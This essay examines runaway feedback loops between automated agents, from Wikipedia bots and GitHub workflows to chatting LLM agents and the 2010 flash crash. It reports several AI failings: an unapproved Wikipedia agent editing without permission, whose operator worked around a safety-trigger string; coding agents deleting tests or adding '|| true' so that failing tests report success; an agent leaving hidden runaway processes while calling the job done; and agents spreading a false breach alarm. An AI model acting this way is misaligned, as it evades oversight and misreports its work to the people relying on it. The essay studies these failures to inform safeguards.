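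Geiger and Halfaker also knew the English edition best. They identified 1.39% of its reverts as bot fights and at most 0.03% in any other edition, but could not classify about 5% of reverts in the Japanese and Portuguese editions. Their filter leaves about 0.9% of reverts in the English edition as possible conflicts, compared with 0.5% across all seven editions. Even if 4% of reverts in every edition were conflicts, at most about one in 2,500 bot edits to articles would be part of one. Tsvetkova and colleagues were right that well-meant bots can undo each other's work for years, but they greatly overestimated how often it happens.

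### How Wikipedia limits its bots

Wikipedia's bot policy requires bots to be harmless, useful and approved, to use accounts separate from their owners' and to have responsible operators. An owner applies to the Bot Approvals Group for permission to carry out one specific task. Other editors can comment on the application, and the bot can't start until its owner has answered their concerns. Owners of other bots can spot a clash at this stage, but only if they read the application and foresee how the two programs will interact. A reviewer would have had little chance of predicting CyberBot II's bug.

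The ten-second wait between edits limits how many pages a faulty bot can damage before someone notices, but it doesn't stop two bots from repeatedly undoing each other's edits. It allows 8,640 edits a day, so it would not have slowed the formatter and the restorer, which each commit once every two minutes.

Editors can also add the tag `{{nobots}}` to a single page to keep bots from editing it. This can end an oscillation on that page without stopping the bots' work elsewhere, but only if a bot's developer has programmed it to skip tagged pages.

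Every bot has a known operator, so anyone who notices a problem knows whom to tell. Operators must respond to complaints, and the approvals group can withdraw permission if they don't. Developers fixed the problems with Mathbot, CyberBot II and RussBot without much difficulty once they learned of them. Agreement can take longer when operators want different things. Mathbot's lists also linked to pages that other editors' bots were programmed to avoid linking to, and people debated this for two months and 17,500 words before settling on separate lists.

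If an operator is asleep or disagrees, any administrator can temporarily block the bot's account. The English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators in 2017. A block works as a manual circuit breaker. Blocking either bot stops the two from undoing each other's edits, so the administrator doesn't need to find the bug or decide which bot is right. The bot has its own account, so its owner can still edit and join the discussion.

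Someone still has to notice the loop before using most of these powers. That helps explain why a bot that deleted references ran for only days, while one that made invisible changes to links ran for years.

### Language-model agents on Wikipedia

These rules suit a bot with one task and a declared account. In March 2026 editors had to apply them to an agent that chose its own topics. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account of that name, which used Anthropic's model Claude to write new articles. When editors recognised the style and asked about it, the agent disclosed that it was an AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*, it also admitted it had not applied for bot approval, and an administrator blocked it for editing autonomously at scale without permission.

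An editor had also tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude. The agent stopped posting, but when an editor tried the string again about a week later, it had no effect, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then posted a complaint about the editors on its own discussion page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit, and Wikipedia withdrew that permission too. Unlike the string, the block did not depend on how the agent's software reacted, because Wikipedia's own servers enforced it.

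The case added to a debate among editors about whether the existing rules cover such agents. Some thought the ban on unapproved "bot-like editing" already covered them. Others pointed out that an agent can edit at a human pace, so it may not show the speed and volume that usually reveal a bot. The bot policy in force in 2024 covered all automated editing at any speed, including scripts that merely assist a person.

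On 20 March 2026, editors also prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) lists two exceptions: copy-editing one's own writing and helping to translate articles from other language editions. An earlier guideline had prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the new rule, presented it as a response to both people and agents. The rule concerns text, but an agent that only repaired links or moved categories would still need approval as a bot.

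Approval only works if operators ask for it. On 19 March 2026, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that disguised its origin. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found edits by OpenAI agents that nobody had disclosed or submitted for approval. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some were attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. The foundation had to investigate to trace the edits.

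None of these agents is known to have been in a loop with another bot. But if an undeclared agent kept restoring its own version of a page, other editors might mistake it for a stubborn person, and they would have no operator to contact.

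## Bots that trigger bots in code repositories

Owners of code repositories connect bots on purpose, whereas bots on Wikipedia usually came into conflict because they happened to edit the same page. The owners set one program to run when another pushes code, fails or comments, and the next step can begin within seconds. Most of these chains end when one program has nothing left to do, but a loop forms if every program in the chain always has more to do.

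### How common automations form loops

A single workflow can trigger itself in a loop. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, a commenter described a workflow that runs on every commit to the main branch, generates a file and pushes a new commit if the file has changed. Normally the second run produces an identical file and the chain stops. But if the file contains the time it was created, every run changes it, so each commit triggers another. The owner can end the loop by leaving the time out of the file or ignoring it in the comparison.

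A CI fixer is an agent that starts when a test run fails and pushes a patch, which starts the tests again. GitHub's default block on workflow credentials would break this loop, but it would also leave the patch untested, so owners may give the fixer other credentials. If the tests fail because the password for a test database has expired, no change to the code can help, yet every failure starts another attempt. If each round takes ten minutes of testing and five of patching, the fixer pushes 96 useless patches a day.

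The fixer can also end the loop without fixing the code. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that some agents get past failing tests by removing them, or by adding `|| true` to the test command, which makes it report success even when tests fail. A cap on attempts wouldn't catch this, because the loop stops before reaching the cap and the result looks like a repair.

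Large projects are adopting automatic fixers anyway. The developers of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, accepted a proposal, *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*, for a bot that repairs build files and submits the repairs itself. One participant asked the proposers to consider having a person submit the bot's patches instead. That would be slower, but a loop could not continue past one patch without a person's consent.

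A review bot and a coding agent can trigger each other with comments and pushes until a review contains nothing to act on. This may take many rounds, because a language model can raise a different point each time and every fix gives it new code to criticise. If 90% of reviews lead to exactly one more push and the rest lead to none, the expected total is 10 pushes, including the first.

The number of pushes in such a loop can also grow. Suppose each push triggers a review with three comments, and the coding agent runs separately for each comment and pushes a separate fix. Each push then leads to three more, so the reproduction number (R) is 3 and the sixth round has 729 pushes. Running the agent once per review, with all the comments together, brings R back to 1 or below.

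Some projects require an explicit command before a bot responds to a comment. In Flutter, Google's project for building apps, the *gemini dispatch* workflow file requests a review when a pull request opens or when a comment begins with `@gemini-cli /review`, so an ordinary comment from another bot doesn't trigger one. This offers little protection against an agent that can post the command itself.

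A dependency updater and a formatter can repeatedly overwrite each other's layout of the same file. The updater raises a package's version from 2.3 to 2.4 and writes the dependency file in its own style. The formatter sorts the entries and pushes the result to the same branch. If the updater then rebuilds the branch to match its own output, the formatter sorts the file again, and the file oscillates between the two layouts. The exchange ends after one round if the updater leaves a branch alone once another account has committed to it.

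Labels can cause loops just as files can. The bug report *Labeler removes label that is already set by Dependabot* describes a labelling workflow that wrongly deleted labels from the dependency updater's pull requests. The user complained only about missing labels; a loop would have required another program to put them back. In January 2026, two workflows in a Google project did form such a loop, with one removing labels and the other restoring them.

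### The gemini-cli label loop

Gemini CLI lets programmers use Google's Gemini models from a command line. Its developers sort incoming issues with labels, and `status/need-triage` marks an issue that still needs sorting. In mid-January, at 10 or 11 in the evening, a developer with the username bdmorgan submitted two workflows and went to sleep. One removed the `status/need-triage` label under certain conditions. The other restored any label removed by someone other than a project maintainer and posted a friendly explanation.

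1. The first workflow removed the label from an issue, acting through the project's own bot account.
2. The removal started the second workflow. The bot account didn't count as a maintainer, so the workflow restored the label and posted its explanation.
3. The issue again met the conditions for removing the label, and the first workflow removed it.

By morning, the issues that had changed overnight had dozens, hundreds or thousands of these messages. On issue 16728, GitHub showed the first few entries and hid 4,609 more. The entries include label changes as well as comments. If each cycle left at least three entries (a label removal, a label restoration and a comment), the two workflows repeated the cycle at most about 1,540 times on that issue. Commenters on frontpage linked four other affected issues opened the same day.

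Some of them took the exchange for an AI arguing with itself. Others noticed that the replies always used the same canned wording, and bdmorgan's explanation involves only two fixed rules. The workflows acted through a GitHub app, which is probably why GitHub's block on its default workflow credentials didn't stop them. One commenter estimated that the loop had sent 46,000 emails, but this assumed ten subscribers and a separate email for every entry.

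One person wrote both rules and submitted them on the same evening, so separate ownership can't explain this loop. *What's Changed*, the release notes for version 0.26.0, lists a change by bdmorgan to ensure that the label is "never cleared automatically". Each rule made sense on its own, but the second was written on the mistaken assumption that only maintainers and outsiders might remove a label, when the project's own automation could too.

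A commenter identified pull request 16762, titled "robust label enforcement with permission checks", as the fix. According to the release notes, it was the third of three. The first, 16746, made the enforcing workflow ignore all bots, and the second, 16751, also mentions fixing a bot loop. A later change, 17060, altered how a workflow recognises maintainers. The titles suggest a trade-off. Ignoring all bots prevents a loop with any of them, including bots added later, but it also lets any bot remove a protected label. A permission check enforces the rule more precisely, but a new bot without the right permission could restart the loop.

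The canned replies in this case needed no language model, but labels can also control when a model runs. Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes* describes the project's later workflow, which runs hourly and has a Gemini model analyse issues that have no labels or still need triage. A fault that kept restoring the need-triage label could therefore cause a paid model call every hour for each affected issue.

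The same document describes two workflows that may conflict without looping. One runs every 15 minutes and makes the labels on each pull request match those on its linked issue, removing any that don't belong. The other adds a label for the size of the change. If that description is literally accurate, the first workflow would remove the size labels. But the size workflow normally runs only when someone opens or reopens a pull request or pushes new code to it. Removing a size label doesn't start it, so the pull request would be left without one.

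### Repeated requests for a review

In March 2026, an autonomous agent named Bob repeatedly asked Greptile, another company's AI review bot, to review the same code. The agent described the incident in *How I Debugged My Own Spam* (Bob, 2026). A monitoring script checked the agent's open pull requests every 30 minutes. If it found no earlier review request, it posted the comment `@greptileai review`, which starts a Greptile review. On 17 March, 34 of these comments appeared on one pull request within four hours and 11 on another within 19 minutes.

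To avoid posting duplicates, the script first queried GitHub for the number of existing requests. GitHub limits how often a program can make such queries, and when it rejected one, the script set the count to 0 and posted a request as if none existed. Engineers call such a check "fail-open" because the action goes ahead when the check fails. The first fix was to set the count to 99 instead, so that a failed check blocked the request.

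The faulty default can't be the whole explanation, though. A script that ran every half hour and posted once per run would have left about 8 comments in four hours, and no more than one in 19 minutes. More than one session or script was probably posting, which fits the faults found over the next two days.

The day after the first fix, eight more requests appeared on a different pull request. *Three Race Conditions and an Elegant Insight* (Bob, 2026) describes the sequence. A work session and a monitoring session checked the pull request at almost the same moment and found no requests. Neither could see the other's comment yet, so both passed the guard and posted. This is a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two programs, and testing either session alone would not reveal it.

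The agent added a lock, which lets only one session at a time carry out a protected step. At first the lock covered the posting but not the check, so several sessions could still find no requests and then post after that result was out of date. Three more duplicates appeared on a fourth pull request. A helper function also failed open by default. The agent corrected both faults, then found a separate script that posted requests without using the guard.

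Most of this was not strictly a feedback loop, because the timer would have started the monitoring script whether or not it had posted before. But the last fault was a real loop. On one pull request, Greptile acknowledged each request with an emoji but never delivered a review. After 20 minutes the script treated the acknowledgement as out of date and sent another request, seven times in all. The fix was to cap requests at three when no review arrives, whatever the reason.

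Erik, the agent's operator, suggested a simpler change. Greptile reviews new pull requests automatically, so the agent had never needed to request a first review. The agent now requests only follow-up reviews, and only if the earlier score was below the maximum and there are new commits. Bob credits the agent's own monitoring with catching every incident, but also reports that Erik pointed out the first one. By the time of the post, the system had run for 14 hours without a new incident, which is little reassurance after three incidents in two days.

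### Why Claude Code's action refuses bots by default

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and an official GitHub action lets project owners run it in their workflows. When someone adds commits to an open pull request, GitHub records a `synchronize` event. If that event starts Claude and Claude pushes a commit, the commit triggers another `synchronize` event, which starts Claude again. Rapid runs of this kind had been getting users banned, according to *fix* (ashwin-ant, 2026), a code change merged on 15 January 2026.

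Since that change, the action looks up the account that triggered a workflow and refuses to run if the account belongs to a bot. The check already existed, but the action's automation mode had skipped it. A comment on the change proposed a test to confirm that the action also refuses to run when the lookup fails, a case in which Bob's first guard allowed the run.

Owners can allow particular bots through a setting called `allowed_bots`, or allow all of them with an asterisk. Some projects need this setting. Four days after the change, Ihor Solodrai, a developer working on automated tests for the Linux kernel, reported that the change had stopped the project's AI code reviews. The project had unknowingly relied on the check being absent. He restored the reviews by listing the permitted bots.

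An exception of this kind removes the protection for every event that a listed bot causes, because the list limits which bots may start Claude but not how often or in response to what. Suppose an owner allows a formatter that pushes whenever Claude's code has the wrong layout. Every push by the formatter can start Claude, and if Claude responds each time with another badly formatted commit, the two are in a loop. With an asterisk in the list, Claude's own pushes can start it too.

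The default does not give complete protection either, because it depends on the type of account, and a bot that uses a person's access token appears under that person's name. It also blocks useful events along with harmful ones, which is why the kernel developers lost their reviews. An owner who wants bots to start Claude safely therefore needs a second limit that still applies to the bots on the list.

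### Measured volume and inferred loops

More than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve an agent. In its advice to reviewers, GitHub reports that its Copilot review bot has done over 60 million reviews, after growing tenfold in less than a year. These figures don't measure how often one agent's action triggers another's. GitHub also warns in the same advice about agents that respond to a review but miss the point and go in circles, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

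In research on coding bots, "loop" does not always mean a repeating exchange. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that coding agents and the bots reviewing their work often came from the same provider. It called these pairings "closed PR-review loops" and warned that they may reinforce that provider's biases. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* uses "closed-loop AI review" for any case in which one AI agent contributes code and another reviews it, even if a person also takes part. This definition includes pull requests that receive only one AI review.

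There is less evidence about repetition. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This increase is modest and concerns human reviewers. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) compares the number of reviewer-bot comments per pull request with acceptance and the time to a decision. A high number of comments could come from a loop or from one long review of a large change.

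Two studies measured how often CI runs succeed on agents' pull requests. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (2026) covers 61,837 runs in 2,355 repositories. Of its five agents, Copilot and Codex had the highest success rates, about 93% and 94%. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) found a lower rate, about 75% across 99,930 runs, in a sample of pull requests in which agents had edited YAML configuration files. The samples differ too much for either rate to represent agents in general.

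These rates allow a rough estimate of how long a CI fixer's loop would last. Suppose the agent pushes one new patch whenever at least one test run fails, and that runs fail independently. R is then the chance that a push has a failed run.

| Runs per push | Failure rate per run | R | Expected pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.76 | 4.2 |

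The loop dies out in all four cases. The danger is in individual cases that differ from the average, such as the expired password, where every push fails and R stays at 1. Runs on the same code tend to fail together, which would lower these estimates. But a pull request that has failed once is probably more likely than others to fail again, which would raise them.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) measured the downsides of giving agents another attempt. In the experiment, three Anthropic models repaired rule violations in code, either alone or with feedback from an automatic checker.

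| Model | Runs needing a second session | Cost per change, alone | Cost per change, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | 14% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

The cost rose by between 90% and 180%, partly because of the checker itself. With the checker's feedback, Sonnet produced repairs that compiled in 90% of runs. This feedback loop was useful and its cost is known, but it provides little evidence about how often agents in real repositories fail to stop.

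*The Retry Storm*, an essay from Basil's Workshop, argues that agents retry failed CI runs, that the retries overload GitHub, and that the overload causes more runs to fail. It reports that in October 2025 GitHub was planning for ten times its capacity, and by February 2026 for thirty times, and suggests that retries explain the increase.

Such a loop is possible, since it has the same structure as the retry storms in other computer systems. But the essay infers it from a correlation in the study of 61,837 runs (the essay gives the total as 208,843). Repositories with more frequent contributions from agents had lower CI success rates, but they may simply have more demanding tests. The study also can't support the essay's claim that agents fail more often than people, because all of its runs came from agents' pull requests. GitHub would need more capacity if agents opened more pull requests,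 even if they never retried. A rise in runs per pull request during outages would be better evidence of a loop, but the essay doesn't include that measurement.

Agents that work in parallel may also add load when their changes conflict, meaning they alter the same code in ways GitHub can't combine automatically. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) measured how often such conflicts occur. CI may test several branches that can never all be merged, and an automated pipeline may start another agent to resolve the conflict. If that agent's changes conflict with a third branch, the process could continue. The study presents the wasted computing and extra model calls as hypotheses, because it did not examine CI logs or token use.

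## Language-model agents that keep answering each other

The two workflows in the Gemini CLI loop reacted to a label, so a comment such as "Thanks, that's all for today" would not have triggered them. Language-model agents can write sensible replies to such a comment and then to each other's replies. If every new message in a chat channel starts the agents in it, they can keep triggering each other without a conflict over a file.

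Dan Shipper runs Every, a media and software company whose employees each have an agent in the company's chat channels. He thinks agents keep answering each other because developers train models for conversations between two parties, which leaves the models bad at judging when to stay out of a group discussion. Answering every message from a person does little harm because the person eventually leaves, but another agent may keep replying.

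A conversation also has no natural end. A coding agent can stop when all tests pass, but two agents discussing how to coordinate their work have no similar way to check that they are done. If one announces that it has finished, that announcement is a new message the other can answer. *Agents of Chaos* describes a researcher pressing an agent named Ash to leave a chat server. Ash declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered again whenever someone new addressed it. Its software gave it no way to mute the channel.

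Conversation between agents can also create new work. Two agents that start by comparing notes may propose a shared document, then a format for it, then a schedule for reviewing it. Each proposal is a reasonable next step, and the exchange looks like progress to someone reading the log.

The cost per message also rises as the exchange gets longer, even at an R of 1, because a model normally rereads the conversation before each reply. If two agents exchange 60 messages of 200 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments providers use to measure text), they write 12,000 tokens but read about 354,000. With 120 messages, they read about four times as much. Software that summarises or drops old messages limits this growth.

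### Four attempts to start a loop

The most detailed experiment on such loops is a case study in *Agents of Chaos*, for which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make a group of agents fail. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine and could edit its own instructions. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, email, files and a command line. Two of the agents, Ash and Flux, ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model and shared a Discord chat server with the researchers.

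OpenClaw can also start an agent when nobody has written to it. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and a cron job can start it at a set time. Both mechanisms often failed during the study. Even when they worked, the agents rarely used them to pursue a goal on their own and usually asked a person for instructions.

The researchers got the idea for the experiment from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The test that separates real conflicts between Wikipedia bots from maintenance would have helped. If the user had stopped writing, the exchange would probably have died out.

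The researchers then set out to produce a real loop. Someone who did not own the agents made four attempts, all through Discord messages.

In the first, this person asked Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, which a scheduled task had updated. It checked again at increasing intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped, which was a sensible way to apply the request's end condition.

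The second request had no such condition. Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and also monitor that file for signs that it was out of date, so every check would change the file it was checking. Ash wrote two small programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, started both in the background and announced that the setup was complete. Ash itself did not get stuck repeating the check, but both programs would run forever. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources, conflicts over the files and processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left the two programs running and offered to build a more scalable version.

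This was arguably worse than an endless chat. People on the server could have seen Ash posting, but the two programs ran out of sight on the owner's machine and no longer needed the model. Anyone judging by the conversation would have thought the job was over.

For the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their recent projects. Flux read back its own messages, which Discord had labelled with its user ID, and thought they came from a second copy of itself. It wrote that it must be one agent in two sessions, or a copy made from the same files, and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash precisely identified the mistake but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

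In *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, the journalist Evan Ratliff describes having two copies of an AI version of himself phone each other in 2024. The copies asked about each other's children, who had the same names and hobbies, but neither copy remarked on the coincidence.

The fourth attempt produced a lasting loop. The user told Ash and Flux to act as relays, each answering every message from the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The opening question was about how agents coordinate. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The two agents designed a coordination protocol and turned it into a "skill", a reusable set of instructions. Flux also created a cron job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

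The instruction guaranteed an R of 1 by requiring an answer to every message and a question in every answer. The experiment therefore shows that agents will obey an order to keep talking, but not that they start such loops themselves. At $10 per million tokens, the loop's 60,000 tokens would cost only 60 cents, though rereading would add to this if the token count covers only what the agents wrote.

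The bigger concern for an owner is that a stranger could start the loop at the owner's expense, and that it ran for over a week before the owner intervened. *Agents of Chaos* classes this as an attack. The cron job also matters because it could trigger Flux even if Ash stopped replying. But this was one pair of agents on one model, and the researchers set out to show that failures could happen, not to measure how often they do.

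### A company of agents and its outing

Ratliff's agents kept each other talking without being told to. In the summer of 2025, he set up HurumoAI, a start-up whose other founders and first employees were all agents. They could use email, phones and the workplace chat program Slack, and each had a document that recorded everything it had said and done. At first they did nothing unless something triggered them, such as an email, a calendar alert or a Slack message. Ratliff then found that they triggered each other. One would mention a made-up weekend hike, another would say it loved that trail, and a third would join in. As far as he could tell, they would go on like this until they had used up his credits on Lindy AI, the platform that ran them.

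The best-known case began with a joke about a company offsite. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, at a cost of $30. In Rock-Torcivia's account, Ratliff, the journalist, shut them down, while Ratliff himself says that such conversations generally end when the credits run out. In both accounts, the agents did not stop by themselves.

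The chat was expensive, at roughly 20 cents a message, but it doesn't look like the number of messages grew explosively. If all five of HurumoAI's agents had answered the joke and each had then answered every message from the other four, they would have passed 150 messages in the fourth round, probably within minutes. They took two hours, which suggests that most messages drew about one reply, or that the platform limited how quickly the agents could respond.

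In Pioneers of AI's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, Ratliff recalls another incident, which began when he logged into the account of Megan, the sales and marketing agent, from his phone. The login triggered an automatic security alert by email. Megan contacted Kyle, the agent that served as chief executive, and the two talked by phone without anyone having asked them to. They decided that there had been a security breach and began telling everyone to change their passwords. A person would probably have asked first whether a colleague had just logged in. Ratliff was initially impressed that Megan had acted on its own. This makes the case awkward for designers of such systems, because the same initiative that spread the false alarm would have been valuable in a real breach.

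Ratliff tried two ways of limiting the five agents. In their prompts, he told them to contribute to a conversation only once or twice. For meetings, his technical adviser, Maty Bohacek, wrote a script that gave each agent a fixed number of turns and ended the meeting at once if any agent exceeded it. The script was the stronger limit because it enforced the count, whereas a model can fail to follow its prompt.

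Every's experience shows that models do ignore such prompts. The company tells its agents to stay silent unless they have something useful to add, but Brandon Gell, who works there, says they are not good at following this instruction. Shipper describes agents in a shared channel going back and forth until a person tells them to stop because they are "burning millions of tokens". This is a general description, without a date or a log, and it comes from people who sell such agents, although it reflects badly on their own product.

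### All night in the shop

Gell suggests adding a boss, a second agent whose only job is to decide whether a message is worth sending, and cites Anthropic's office shop as a case where this worked. The shop's records are less encouraging. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop for employees. In the second phase, they gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius had to report to Cash in a Slack channel for agents.

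Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents Cash and Claudius had chatted all night and drifted from business into "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash proclaimed an ultimate final achievement, and Claudius replied with an ultimate final confirmation and a list of metrics. Both messages were in effect attempts to end the conversation, but each gave the other agent something new to celebrate. The agents reported that the episode lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes, but this figure may be unreliable because they also claimed an infinite sales pipeline.

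Cash was also an unreliable check on the shop's generosity. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, so they shared many weaknesses, and a supervisor prone to the same loop as the agent it oversees can end up taking part in it.

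Anthropic eventually curbed the overnight conversations with "more aggressive prompting". So prompts can limit such loops, at least for two agents whose owners watch them and revise the wording after each failure.

### What models talk about when nothing stops them

Anthropic had described similar conversations in May 2025, before the shop had a manager. They took place between two copies of Claude Opus 4 and appeared in the system card for the Claude 4 models, a report on the models' abilities and risks. *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself*, an article in Nautilus, reports that the copies received only open-ended prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In more than 90% of the conversations, according to a summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of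 symbols with a tiny vocabulary. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

Ko and Geiping mention one possible explanation: each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. The two Amazon booksellers multiplied their prices in the same way. The number of messages per round stays constant while some feature of their content grows, such as the superlatives in the shop's messages.

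Later models from several companies behave similarly. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five dialogues between each of seven models and a copy of itself. Every dialogue began with "Hello!", had no assigned task and lasted 60 messages. A language model sorted stretches of the dialogues into six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases within the first 30 messages and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, more advanced models that were also in the study, took no part in the dialogues.

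The drift did not make the models more willing to help with dangerous requests. After the dialogues, those with room to improve gave safe answers to harmful questions more often than before. The spiritual content may have contributed little to this improvement, since a dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's model safer. Grok became overcautious and refused about six times as many harmless questions as before.

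Having a topic does not fully prevent drift. Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 controversial subjects, each for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or another model. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then compared where the debates ended. Debates between copies started out alike and moved towards values typical of the model.

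Ko and Geiping's main score for how distinct these regions are is less informative than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own end points. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but two models with the same scatter of end points would score 2, and several models scored below 2. Their repeated runs, which ended in similar regions, are better evidence, as is a version without assigned sides, which showed the same pattern.

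When different models were paired, Claude Haiku changed little and shifted its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A loop between different models is therefore harder to predict from tests of each model alone. Ko and Geiping also cite earlier work in which a model repeatedly paraphrased a text and ended up alternating between two versions, as the formatter and the restorer did with their file.

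None of these experiments tested whether models would stop on their own. The researchers fixed the number of messages in advance, and their scripts requested each new message regardless of what was in the last one. Even if two models would have stopped after "Goodbye", they had to produce dozens more messages, which may account for some of the strangeness. The results show what a loop between models is likely to contain when something else keeps it running.

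### Which loops nobody asked for

Ratliff warns that an experiment with agents is hard to interpret without its full prompt, because a single phrase about being philosophical can be enough to make the agents philosophical. He makes this point about Anthropic's shop, whose full prompts the company has not published. His own agents talked about start-ups for as long as he let them, usually 30 minutes to an hour, and did not turn to philosophy unless he added something to their prompts. They also kept to venues and dates for more than 150 messages, well past the point at which four of the models in the open-ended dialogues had drifted. A role and a concrete task therefore probably keep a conversation on its subject, though they don't end it.

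The shop is harder to classify. Claudius had instructions to report to Cash, and Sonnet 4.5 tends towards spiritual language when left to itself, but there is no sign that anyone wanted a conversation that lasted all night. People set up the reporting channel, and the agents kept the conversation going themselves. The hiking stories and the outing are similar, since Ratliff had arranged for messages to trigger his agents but never told them to keep answering. Megan's response to the security alert is the clearest case of agents starting something themselves, although an incoming email triggered them.

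Exchanges between language-model agents lasted where the software prompted an agent each time another one wrote, or where a person had told it to respond. Agents did not keep talking everywhere they met. Most comments on Moltbook received no reply, and Ash and Flux mostly waited for instructions when nobody had told them to relay messages.

The trigger does not fully explain why agents keep replying, since Every's agents were explicitly allowed to stay silent but often replied anyway. An experiment could separate the trigger's effect from the agents' own tendency to reply by giving them a finished task, triggering them on every message and counting how many messages they send before they choose silence. Until someone runs this experiment on current models, an owner who connects agents to a shared channel has to assume that one agent's polite closing remark may prompt another to reply.

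## Flash crashes and trading halts

Trading programs react to each other faster than the agents that spent $30 in two hours chatting about HurumoAI's outing, and they handle far more money. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after sharp price moves, decades ago, so they have the longest record of stopping a fast loop before anyone understands it.

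### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash started in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices had been falling all day and buyers were becoming scarce when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The press identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length.

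On 6 May, the company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

The rule was based on the assumption that a busy market can absorb a large sale. It often can, but volume is only a rough guide to liquidity, the ease of selling without moving the price. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell constantly and avoid holding large positions. They soon sold what they had bought, often to each other. Every resale added to the volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) identifies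 this loop as the core of the regulators' explanation.

Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading within the minute, counting the sale itself and all the resales. A minute later, the program sells 0.09m more contracts in response. If m is 5, it sells 0.45 more contracts, and the effect fades. If m is above about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale (a reproduction number above 1), and the program speeds up in response to its own activity. m is hard to measure, because a trading record doesn't show which trades would have happened anyway.

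| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. They trade nearly 140,000 contracts in the process, over a third of all volume. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange pauses futures trading. |
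| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then rises. |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent. |
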